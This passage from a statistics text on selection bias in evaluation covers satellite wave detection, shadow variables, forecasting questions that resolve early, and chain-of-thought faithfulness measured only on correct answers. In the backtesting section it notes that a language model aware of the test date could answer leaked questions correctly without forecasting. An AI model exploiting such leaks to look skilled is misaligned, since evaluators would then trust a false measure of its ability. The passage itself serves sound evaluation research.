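*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where matching the class share was not enough. The classifier searches Sentinel-1 satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel below the ocean's surface but leave visible bands on it. Experts then confirm or reject what it finds. The team provisionally estimated that about 5% of images contain such a wave, so they built a test set with that share. They fixed the decision threshold in advance and scored the set once. They then deployed the classifier and compared the test result with the images experts reviewed between 22 July and 28 August 2026.

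| | Sealed test set | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 30,740 | 41,906 |
| Share with a wave | 5% | 18.6% |
| Precision | 0.927 | 0.794 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.669 |
| False positive rate | 0.003 | about 0.04, calculated from the published counts |
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.933 |

The difference in class share can't explain the drop, because it doesn't affect recall and should have raised precision to about 0.98 if the error rates had stayed the same. With thousands of positives, chance can't plausibly explain a 0.16 fall in recall. A badly placed threshold could lower recall or precision, but not AUROC.

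Time may be part of the explanation. Pinelo and colleagues had scored 11,843 images that experts reviewed in roughly the first ten days after the team froze its dataset. At a 5% share, precision had already fallen to 0.810 and the false positive rate had tripled, although AUROC was still 0.987. Location may also contribute, because the satellites photograph the same sites repeatedly and the sealed test set shares sites with the training data. The classifier may therefore have learned what particular places look like. The early images included only 20 waves from new sites, too few to measure recall there.

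Within-class selection probably contributes too. The labels in both columns come from a review queue ordered partly by the classifiers' own scores. The sealed test set contains only waves that somebody had already found, so it probably under-represents faint ones. This would inflate recall, as the blatant conversations do in the running example.

Pinelo and colleagues think the queue inflates field precision, because reviewers see the most confident detections first. But a queue that skips images with scores near zero also leaves out the easiest negatives, which raises the false positive rate and lowers AUROC. The study gives no way to tell how much of the drop is due to time, location or selection.

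### Weighting by label and features together

If the sampling code recorded the rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the repair is easy. Each blatant conversation gets a weight of 2.5 and each subtle one a weight of 10, so recall is

(390 × 2.5 + 60 × 10)/2,000 = 0.79

The reweighted estimate has a larger standard error, about 0.025 compared with 0.018 for 500 harmful conversations drawn at equal rates, because 100 subtle conversations now determine half of the estimate.

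Without the rates, the evaluator has to know how many harmful conversations of each kind there are. Recall would be 0.86 if subtle ones made up 30% of the harmful class instead of 50%, and 0.71 if they made up 70%. That share is hard to determine because people tend to overlook subtle conversations.

Estimating the selection probabilities with a model is hard because the unlabelled cases have no Y. Assuming a particular formula for the probability doesn't always solve this. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) note in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* that different parameter values can fit the same data equally well, even when the outcome is normally distributed and selection follows a logistic curve.

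Positivity can also fail. Pinelo and colleagues cannot reweight their field results because the review queue picks images within each score band by a fixed rule, so some images have no chance of review. They recommend adding a random element to the queue, but this would help only with future data.

### Doubly robust and prediction-powered estimators

Many methods avoid the missing Y by assuming feature-dependent selection, P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). A *doubly robust* estimator uses two models under this assumption. One, e(X), predicts the chance of selection. The other, m(X), predicts the classifier's loss L, which might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate of the average loss is

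(1/N) · Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (Sᵢ/e(Xᵢ)) · (Lᵢ − m(Xᵢ))]

The sum includes the predicted loss for each of the N cases. For each labelled case, it also adds a weighted correction, the actual loss minus the predicted loss. These corrections average to zero if m is right and remove m's error if e is right, so the estimate converges to the true value when either model is correct.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this method to a model moved to a new hospital. They used records from American intensive-care units, where a laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the true error at each hospital. Of the estimators they compared, theirs had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. When they let an unobserved variable influence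 both the labelling and the outcome, every estimator, including theirs, became more biased as that influence grew.

The running example shows how large the error can be when selection depends on the label. Take the original balanced test set, with equal sampling rates within each class, and let the classifier's flag be the only feature. Among labelled conversations, 95.7% of the flagged ones and 9.4% of the others are harmful. A doubly robust estimator applies those shares to all the traffic:

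0.957 × 5,720 + 0.094 × 94,280 ≈ 14,400

The month had only 2,000 harmful conversations. Estimated precision stays at 0.957 and estimated recall is 0.38. Both models fit the labelled data reasonably well. The error arises because the evaluator chose conversations by label, so the labelled ones don't resemble the unlabelled ones with the same flag. Class weights would have given the right answer, so the name "doubly robust" is misleading for anyone working with a test set sampled by label.

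Weighted prediction-powered inference depends on the same assumption, that labelling is independent of the outcome given the features. Datta and Polson (2025) state this in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, where they weight each labelled case's prediction error by the inverse of its labelling probability. They tested the method on an American health survey, estimating average body mass index when younger people were more likely to have a label. The chance of having a label was 88% at age 20 and 27% at age 80, and age was a recorded feature. The plain average of the labelled cases was biased, while the weighted estimate came close to the true mean of 27.04. The unweighted prediction-powered estimate also came close, so this was a fairly easy test.

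In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that independence, using a dataset of house prices with predictions made from satellite images. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method they compared gave biased estimates, and so did a standard analysis of the labelled houses alone. They advise researchers to justify the independence assumption from the study's design and outside knowledge, because it can hardly be tested with the data.

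### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* lets the evaluator estimate selection probabilities that depend on an unseen label. It is a variable Z, recorded for every case, that meets two conditions:

- Z predicts the label, even among cases with the same other features X.
- Z has no further connection with selection once the label and X are known.

Miao and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in which some teachers didn't return their assessments. Whether a teacher responded may have depended on how the child was doing. Every child also had a report from a parent, which probably agrees with the teacher's view to some extent but is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. In a Chinese housing survey, some owners didn't know their home's current value. Most remembered the original price, which predicts the current value but probably has little to do with whether the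 owner knows it.

The method works because S/π(X, Y) has an average of 1 among cases with the same features and label. By the second condition, this is still true among cases that also share the same Z. Averaging over the unknown label then gives an equation that holds for every value of X and Z:

E[S/π(X, Y) | X, Z] = 1

Unlabelled cases have S = 0 and contribute nothing to the average, so the evaluator doesn't need their labels. The equation requires the weights of the labelled cases with each value of X and Z to add up to the number of cases in the population with that value.

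If selection depends only on the label, all the features together meet the second condition. Zhao and Ma (2019), in *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism*, treat this as a special case, where π(X, Y) becomes π(Y) and all of X serves as the shadow variable. In the original running example, the classifier's flag can be Z. The equations are then those of the confusion-matrix method, which therefore uses the flag as a shadow variable.

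The flag stops being a valid shadow variable once the archive is more likely to include blatant conversations, because the classifier also flags those more often. If it is used anyway, with the actual count of 5,495 flags, the estimated harmful total is about 1,740 instead of 2,000, and recall stays at 0.90.

The evaluator needs another variable. Suppose that new accounts produce more harmful conversations, and that the people who filled the archive saw only the text, so account age didn't influence them. Suppose also that it has no indirect link with selection, for instance through a writing style that reviewers notice. The flag can then be part of X, which allows the selection rates to differ between caught and missed conversations. If 60% of the missed harmful conversations and 10% of the unflagged harmless ones come from new accounts, the equations for unflagged conversations are

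new accounts: 30 · w(harmful) + 48 · w(harmless) = 9,663

old accounts: 20 · w(harmful) + 432 · w(harmless) = 84,842

The weights are 8.5 and 196. The 50 missed conversations in the test set therefore stand for 425, which is correct.

But small chance differences in the sample change this answer greatly. If the test set had happened to contain 52 harmless conversations from new accounts instead of 48, the estimated number of missed conversations would be negative. With 44, it would be almost 2,000. A difference of four is well within the ordinary variation for a sample of this size.

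There can also be too few equations to determine the selection probabilities. Miao and colleagues show that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough for a yes-or-no label but can fail for a label with three values, because there are then three selection probabilities and only two equations. They also propose a doubly robust estimator that uses a shadow variable. It needs a correct model of how strongly the outcome affects the odds of selection, and getting either of its other two models right doesn't make up for an error in that one.

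### When the shadow variable is weak

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, used simulations with 8,000 cases to study the effect of weakening the link between the shadow variable and the outcome. He computed 95% confidence sets for the effect of the outcome on selection, using a method that remains valid when the link is weak. When the correlation between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome it tracks was 0.5, 89% of these sets had finite limits. When it was 0.05, only 7% did, so the data usually couldn't rule out arbitrarily strong selection. Conventional intervals are always finite, but at a correlation of 0.05 they contained the true value about 90% of the time instead of 95%.

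Bücker then returned to a study of consumer credit that he had published with colleagues in 2013. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications, and only those customers could repay or default. The study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on acceptance. But it had almost no relation to repayment either. Its test statistic was 0.33, and Bücker's threshold for a useful variable is 10. He and his colleagues had originally estimated that a good risk had about 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad risk with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's rough 95% range for this ratio is 1.6 to 630,000. The weights in that model also reduce the 9,780 applications to an effective sample size of 154.

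None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was usable. Four showed no clear effect on acceptance but predicted repayment poorly. The only one that predicted repayment well enough, the credit bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. In a larger dataset from the lending platform Lending Club, with 1.8 million applications from 2014, none of the six characteristics checked was usable either.

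These checks are less conclusive than they seem. In Bücker's simulations, valid shadow variables also appeared to affect selection, because they predict the outcome and the outcome affects selection. His theoretical argument is stronger. A bank that wants to avoid defaults builds its scorecard from whatever predicts default, so a characteristic that helps the scorecard predict default also influences acceptance. A usable shadow variable would have to predict default in a way the scorecard can't represent, such as a U-shaped relationship when the scorecard allows only linear ones. The same difficulty probably affects moderation archives, since reviewers looking for harm will use any good sign of it they can see.

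Chen and colleagues use "weak" in another sense. Their weak shadow variables may predict the outcome too poorly to determine a unique population average, even with unlimited data. Linear programming finds the lowest and highest averages that satisfy the equations, so a poor shadow variable produces a wide range instead of an unstable estimate.

They tested this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing customers determined which ratings would be missing. They also prompted language models to judge each dialogue, for instance on whether the problem was solved, and used these judgements as shadow variables. The average width of the bounds on the mean rating fell from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint was off by 0.06 on average. Simple yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest bounds. Prompts that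 included the customer's personality tended to predict the rating better, but their results were also more likely to reflect traits that affect whether the customer responds.

The second condition held fairly well in this experiment. Among customers with the same rating, the chance of responding varied by less than 0.045 with the model's judgement. But the researchers could measure this only because they had simulated the responses, and nobody can check it from data on real customers. Chen and colleagues therefore also derive bounds for limited violations of this condition, where the odds of responding may vary with the shadow variable by up to a chosen factor.

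### Bounding recall

Without a shadow variable, the evaluator can still work out how bad the selection would have to be to change a conclusion. The odds of recall are the number of harmful conversations caught divided by the number missed. In the test set they are 450/50 = 9. Selection multiplies the true odds by the ratio of two sampling rates, so

true odds = 9/(sampling rate of caught cases/sampling rate of missed cases)

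If caught cases were at most Γ times as likely to enter the test set as missed ones, the true odds that the classifier catches a harmful conversation are at least 9/Γ. In the example, the classifier catches 1,575 harmful conversations, of which 450 are in the test set, and misses 425, of which 50 are in the test set. The ratio of sampling rates is therefore 0.286/0.118 = 2.43. The true odds are 9/2.43 = 3.7, which corresponds to a recall of 0.79.

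The next table also covers selection in the other direction, where missed cases were up to Γ times as likely to be in the test set. The last column is the lowest possible number of caught conversations divided by the 5,495 flags in the traffic, assuming the total of 2,000 harmful conversations is known.

| Γ | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Lowest precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
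| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Sampling error widens these ranges. With Γ = 2, for example, the 95% lower limit for recall is about 0.77 instead of 0.82.

The data don't determine Γ, but the way people collected the cases may suggest a limit. If the evaluator is confident that no harmful conversation was more than four times as likely to enter the archive as any other, Γ can't exceed 4. A team that needs a recall of at least 0.80 can also calculate the largest Γ that still meets the requirement. A recall of 0.80 means odds of 4, so the requirement fails only if Γ is above 9/4 = 2.25. The team can then discuss whether reviewers were more than 2.25 times as likely to archive the conversations the classifier catches as the ones it misses.

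Even modest values of Γ can undermine conclusions. Bücker ran a similar analysis on the bank's existing customers, allowing good applications to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded characteristics. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients were statistically significant in the ordinary analysis of accepted applicants, but only one still had a clear sign at the 95% level in this analysis. Three of the other eight lost theirs even without any selection on the outcome, because he was estimating the coefficients for all applicants, including the rejected ones.

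No finite Γ covers a group that the test set leaves out completely. Suppose the archive contained no subtle conversations. Recall on the test set would be 0.975, but the classifier might catch all of the subtle conversations or none of them, so overall recall could be anywhere from 975/2,000 = 0.49 to 1,975/2,000 = 0.99. Even that range requires knowing that half of the harmful conversations are subtle. Labeling a small random sample of the subtle conversations would narrow it considerably. If the classifier caught 30 out of 50, the 95% interval for overall recall would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. But subtle conversations are hard to find, because only about 1 in 220 unflagged conversations is harmful.

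Wide bounds can still settle a comparison between two systems. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms whose accuracy and fairness depend partly on unobserved labels. If they place no restriction on selection, the data give only a range of possible values. In some cases, though, they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Simpler reasoning of the same kind applies to recall. If a new classifier flags every conversation that the old one flags and some others, its recall is at least as high, however the test set was put together.

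## When the tested system or the passage of time selects the examples

Inverse weighting fails when cases with one outcome have no chance of entering the test set, because their weight would be one divided by zero. This happens routinely in forecasting, where a case has no label until its outcome is known.

### Questions that resolve yes early and no late

A question such as whether a certain volcano will erupt within ten years resolves yes as soon as the volcano erupts, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. If someone asks 1,000 such questions on the same day, each with a 20% chance of a yes, and the eruptions are spread evenly over the ten years, then after five years about 100 questions will have resolved yes, none will have resolved no, and about 900 will still be open.

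A forecaster gave every question a probability of 20%, which was exactly right, but the event happened for every resolved question. The table compares this forecaster with one who greatly overstated every risk, by Brier score (lower is better).

| | The 100 questions resolved after five years | All 1,000 questions after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of yes | 100% | 20% |
| Brier score of a 20% forecast | 0.64 | 0.16 |
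| Brier score of a 90% forecast | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Halfway through, at five years, the bad forecaster looks nearly perfect. Class weights cannot fix this, because the selection probability is 1/2 for a question that will end in yes and 0 for one that will end in no. All 100 resolved questions ended in yes, so no weighting of them can represent the questions that will end in no.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events that happen at random times and a perfect forecaster who knows the distribution of each event's timing. He checked the forecaster's calibration at ten successive dates. The forecasts looked too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

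He also gives the real case of the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 an earthquake sequence with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. The forecast looks wrong if judged now, because the places that have stayed quiet can't count in its favour until 2038.

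To measure the bias in practice, Lehmann collected every resolved yes-or-no question on the forecasting site Metaculus as of August 2024. The data contained 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events, of which only 35 (1.7%) had deadlines after the collection date. One question, for example, asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the observed frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, which is surprisingly large for so few events. The frequency was bound to rise because events with later deadlines had to resolve yes to be in the data.

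### Filtering by scheduled date

A site like Metaculus opens new questions all the time, so its resolved questions include both answers, which makes the bias harder to notice. Suppose a site opens 100 of the ten-year questions at the start of each year, and an evaluator collects the resolved ones at the end of year 15.

| | Questions | Yes | No | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline has passed | 600 | 120 | 480 | 0 |
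| Deadline is still ahead | 900 | 90 | 0 | 810 |

Of the 690 resolved questions, 210 (30%) are yes. A forecaster who gave every question 20% would seem to underestimate risk, while one who gave every question 30% would seem well calibrated. Lehmann points out that the bias can hide a real fault as easily as it can make one appear where none exists.

Lehmann's remedy is to drop every question whose deadline is still ahead, including those that have already resolved. Of the 600 questions left, 120 resolved yes, which is the correct 20%. The filter works because the site set each deadline before anybody knew the outcome. Once the deadline has passed, a question has an answer either way, so its selection probability is 1 for both yes and no. The filter also discards 90 valid answers. Metaculus already adjusts for the bias in its public track record.

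Class weights require the selection probabilities for yes and no. Both are now above zero, at 210/300 = 0.7 for yes and 480/1,200 = 0.4 for no, but the evaluator can't calculate them without the true share of yes, which a calibration check is supposed to find. Even if the evaluator knew that share, every no in the data comes from the site's first six years, so the weights would use those old questions to represent all the recent ones that will resolve to no. If the site has since moved from elections to technology, the weighted data would still lack its recent no answers.

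A five-year-old site has no ten-year questions whose deadline has passed, so filtering by deadline leaves only short-range forecasts. To test longer ones sooner, Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for a probability distribution over time. A forecaster who spreads a 20% chance evenly over ten years also gives a 10% chance for the first five. The evaluator can score that 10% forecast on all 1,000 questions at the halfway point, when 100 events have happened and 900 haven't. If forecasters give only one probability for the whole period, the evaluator has to make an assumption about timing, such as a constant yearly risk. Under that assumption, a 10% chance over 30 years near Ridgecrest becomes about 3.8% over the 11 years to 2019.

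It is easy to filter test questions by the date they resolved when the filter should use their deadlines. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined test sets for backtesting, in which a language model answers questions about events that have already happened but that came after its training data. Halawi and colleagues (2024) had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, regardless of their deadlines. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early, as had at least 10% in a set by Tao and colleagues (2025).

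These questions also leak their answers. Paleka and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040. Similarly, a model that knows it is being tested after five years could get all 100 of the resolved ten-year questions right without forecasting.

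They therefore recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. The year before, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had applied a similar rule to questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold. They kept questions that were due to resolve between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and did resolve in that window. That left just over 500, of which 242 passed their quality checks. The rule also drops questions that were due in the window but resolved yes before May. This does no harm if the forecasts date from 1 May, because nobody would still be asking those questions by then.

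### Questions written from news reports

Resolved questions are scarce, so some researchers have a language model write new ones from news articles published after the events. Articles mostly report things that happened, such as a merger, and not the thousands of companies that didn't merge that week. Questions based on articles will therefore usually resolve yes, as Paleka and colleagues note of their own method.

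A language model changed the key names in questions while keeping their themes, to produce more questions whose answer was no. For example, an article about one company's merger might also lead to a question about a merger at a rival. A second model with internet access looked up the answers, and its error rate was below 5% in tests. The process produced 2,621 questions that resolved in July and August 2024.

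The altered questions make the answers more balanced, but they don't make the set representative. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a news-based set by Dai and colleagues (2025), which had used a similar fix. Many of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set has this problem, though they admit that the judgement is subjective.

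Other questions never get written. When a company closes early in the year, journalists stop covering it, so a method that generates questions from articles is unlikely to produce one about its third-quarter revenue. Someone could reasonably have asked that question the year before, and the correct answer is zero.

An evaluator can't calculate weights for such a set. The ratio of yes to no depends on how many variations the language model wrote, and there is no list of all the questions people could have asked. Without a target population, neither the true share of yes nor a selection probability has a definite value.

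### Questions chosen by their true probability

A simulated world avoids both the waiting and the dependence on news coverage. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim*, from two games and an epidemic model. They run a simulation up to some point, describe its state to a language model and ask what will happen next. Then they replay the simulation 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event happens is its true probability, q. A forecast f scores (f − q)², so the score doesn't depend on which outcome occurred.

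The team also selected on q to get a good spread of difficulty. They generated 23,241 candidate questions from the strategy game FreeCiv. For the main set, they divided the range of q between 0.05 and 0.95 into five equal bands and took 30 questions from each band at each of five time horizons, 750 in all. The candidates' q values cluster near the two ends of that range.

This can penalise a good forecaster. Suppose the candidates' probabilities average 0.2 and nothing in the description tells them apart. The best forecast for every question is then 0.2. On a test set where q runs evenly from 0 to 1, that forecast scores on average

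1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.173

where 1/12 is the variance of q in the test set. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 1/12 = 0.083, about half as much, without knowing anything about the game.

The researchers had the full list of candidates, so they could check how much this mattered. They weighted each question by the number of candidates of its kind (the same band, horizon and question family) divided by the number of those that were selected. They then rescaled the weights so that each family kept its share of the set.

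| | Equal weights | Selection weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average q | 0.501 | 0.462 |
| Average score of the 24 models | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Score of a constant 0.5 forecast | 0.075 | 0.096 |

The models' average and ranking hardly changed. The constant forecast lost some of its unfair advantage but still beat every model, so the sampling alone doesn't explain the models' poor performance.

Weights cannot correct for the benchmark's other selection step. *ForecastBench-Sim* reports separate results for rare events, with q at or below 0.05, and near-certain ones, with q at or above 0.95, so a question with a q of 0.2 has no chance of entering either set. A constant forecast of 0.05 beats all 24 models on the rare events in FreeCiv, but only someone who already knew how the set was chosen would pick that number. Comparisons with a constant forecast also depend on how the sets are combined.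 No model beats a constant 0.5 on the main set or on the near-certain events, but nine do when the rare events are added and all 1,100 questions count equally.

The benchmark contains a little selection on outcomes. The researchers replaced two replays because the civilisation through which they recorded the game had died out. They know how many they replaced, so the effect is easy to bound. Replacing one replay in 1,000 can change a probability by at most 0.001.

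### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers can also select on an outcome on purpose. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly, perhaps because reasoning that led to a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, reviewed 18 papers and found this filter in some analyses, including one of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. They didn't sample the papers systematically, so we can't infer from their review how common the practice is.

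They then measured what the filter does, using arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The model solves each problem twice, once as written and once with an intermediate value changed. Let C = 1 if its answer to the original is correct, and A = 1 if its answer to the edited version is correct, meaning the model followed the change through. A program computes the right answer to both versions, so A is available even for problems the model originally got wrong.

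With the filter, the measured rate is the average of A among cases with C = 1, which is E[AC]/P(C = 1). Subtracting the true rate, E[A], gives the error:

gap = (E[AC] − E[A] · P(C = 1))/P(C = 1) = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

This is pure algebra and needs no assumptions. The same quantity can be written as

gap = P(C = 0) · [P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1 | C = 0)]

or the share of cases thrown out, times the difference between the cases kept and the cases thrown out. The gap is zero if the model gets everything right or if A and C are unrelated.

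In the largest run, the model GLM-5.3 solved 1,000 problems:

| | Original correct | Original wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the change | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| Did not | 216 | 277 | 493 |
| Total | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

The rate is 299/515 = 58.1% with the filter and 50.7% without it, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). An evaluator who had thrown out the wrong answers could say only that the overall rate is between 30% and 78%.

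Three other models had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, the last two small enough to be due to chance. The filter also changed the order of the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the four on all problems, at 55.5%, but came third on correctly answered ones. It was more accurate than the two models that overtook it, so the filter removed fewer of its cases and raised its score less. A ranking that depends on the filter isn't much use, and the top three are too close for these samples to settle which order is right.

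Pan and Pan also show that the filter could in theory rank a much less faithful model above a more faithful one. In their example, the less faithful model has a true rate of 45% and a filtered rate of 50%, while the more faithful one has 70% and 31%. This requires some odd conditions, in which models can sometimes reach an answer by a shortcut, and a model that relies on its written reasoning without a shortcut is right only once in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers raised that success rate to 5%, the share of simulated models that overtook the more faithful one fell from 41% to under 4%.

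### Why weighting by difficulty fell short

The obvious correction is to weight by difficulty. Hard problems are under-represented among the correct answers, and the model follows changes less often on most of them. Pan and Pan measured difficulty by the number of editable steps. They estimated the probability of a correct answer from that number and weighted each correct case by the inverse of the probability. A one-step problem got a weight of about 1.5 and an eleven-step problem about 3.8.

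Weighting lowered the estimate from 58.1% to 56.4%, removing 23% of the error. Using the observed accuracy at each number of steps, instead of a fitted curve, lowered it to 55.5% and removed 34%, so most of the error remained. The weights showed none of the usual warning signs, since the largest was under 4 and the 515 correct cases had an effective sample size of 472.

The weights would have worked if A were independent of C among problems with the same number of steps. Correctly solved eight-step problems could then have stood in for the eight-step problems that the model got wrong. The counts show that they can't:

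| Steps that can be edited | Followed the change, original correct | Followed the change, original wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 74% | 77% |
| 3 | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 7 | 40% | 26% |
| 8 | 50% | 37% |
| 11 | 61% | 53% |

For every number of steps but one, the model followed the change more often on problems it had originally solved. Pan and Pan calculate that differences between problems with the same number of steps account for 57% of the gap.

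This shouldn't be too surprising, since the original and edited versions require much the same arithmetic, and a model that can do one can probably do the other. The number of steps is also a crude measure of difficulty. Accuracy falls from 75% on one-step problems to 30% on eleven-step ones, but the rate of following the change is lowest at seven steps and then rises again. A better measure might remove more of the gap, though the size of the change in the answer accounted for even less of it.

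Pan and Pan could see the failure only because they had A for the wrong answers too. Researchers who have A for every case don't need weights and can average over all the cases, as Pan and Pan recommend. Most questions in ordinary language have no program that computes the right answer after an edit, and for those they advise researchers to state that the result covers correct answers only. Scoring every case still leaves some results ambiguous, because a model that gets the original wrong and the edited version right may have followed its reasoning or been lucky.

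### Models that suppress their own labels

A deployed model can prevent people from finding out whether its predictions were right. Corbin and colleagues, whose five selection rules appeared earlier, also studied this using hospital records from Stanford. They trained three models to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, one each for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium. To avoid pointless tests, an alert suggests skipping a test the doctor has ordered when the model is very sure the result will be normal or very sure it will be abnormal.

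If the doctor agrees with an alert and skips the test, there is no result to compare with the prediction. The model's most confident predictions, which are usually correct, therefore go unlabeled, and the hard cases remain. To measure the effect, Corbin and colleagues took 10,000 past orders with known results for each test and deleted the results that an alert would have prevented. AUROC on the remaining cases understated the true value by up to 20%. A hospital monitoring AUROC this way might conclude that a working tool had failed and switch it off.

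Reweighting can't recover the true AUROC if every confident prediction triggers an alert and every doctor complies. In practice, doctors would ignore some alerts, and an evaluator could weight the resulting labels by how often that happens. Corbin and colleagues advise against this weighting. Whether a doctor ignores an alert probably depends on the patient, and partly on things that aren't in the records.

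One proposal is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5%, each withheld case gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and cases that would never have triggered an alert get a weight of 1. The evaluator discards results from overridden alerts. Selection then depends only on the model's prediction and a random number, so every selection probability is known exactly.

In the simulation, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold. As the threshold loosened and more orders triggered alerts, the unweighted AUROC first fell and then rose back towards the true value. At the loosest thresholds almost every order triggered an alert, so most of the surviving results came from the random 5%, which is a representative sample of nearly all orders.

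Withholding a smaller share of alerts increases the variance. If half of the 10,000 orders triggered alerts, withholding 5% of those alerts would give an effective sample size of about 950, and withholding 1% would give about 200.

The classifier of harmful conversations would have the same problem if it ended every conversation it flagged. Suppose for simplicity that every conversation that runs to its natural end gets a label, and no others do. Then none of the 5,720 flagged conversations would have a label. The only labeled harmful conversations would be the 200 that the classifier missed, so its measured recall would be zero.

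Now suppose the system lets a random 5% of flagged conversations continue. That is 286 conversations, of which about 90 are harmful. The raw recall is 90/(90 + 200) = 0.31. Weighting each flagged conversation by 20 gives 1,800/(1,800 + 200) = 0.90, which is correct. The next table shows how the precision of the estimates depends on the share allowed to continue, assuming the evaluator also uses the known total of 5,720 flags.

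| Share of flagged conversations allowed to continue | Harmful ones among them | Standard error of precision | Standard error of recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 90 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 360 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

In the hospital, withholding an alert leads to one blood test that the patient probably didn't need. Here, the equivalent is letting a conversation continue after the classifier flags it as harmful, and about a third of those conversations are harmful. A company could limit the damage by giving conversations with higher scores a smaller but nonzero chance of continuing, and recording each probability.
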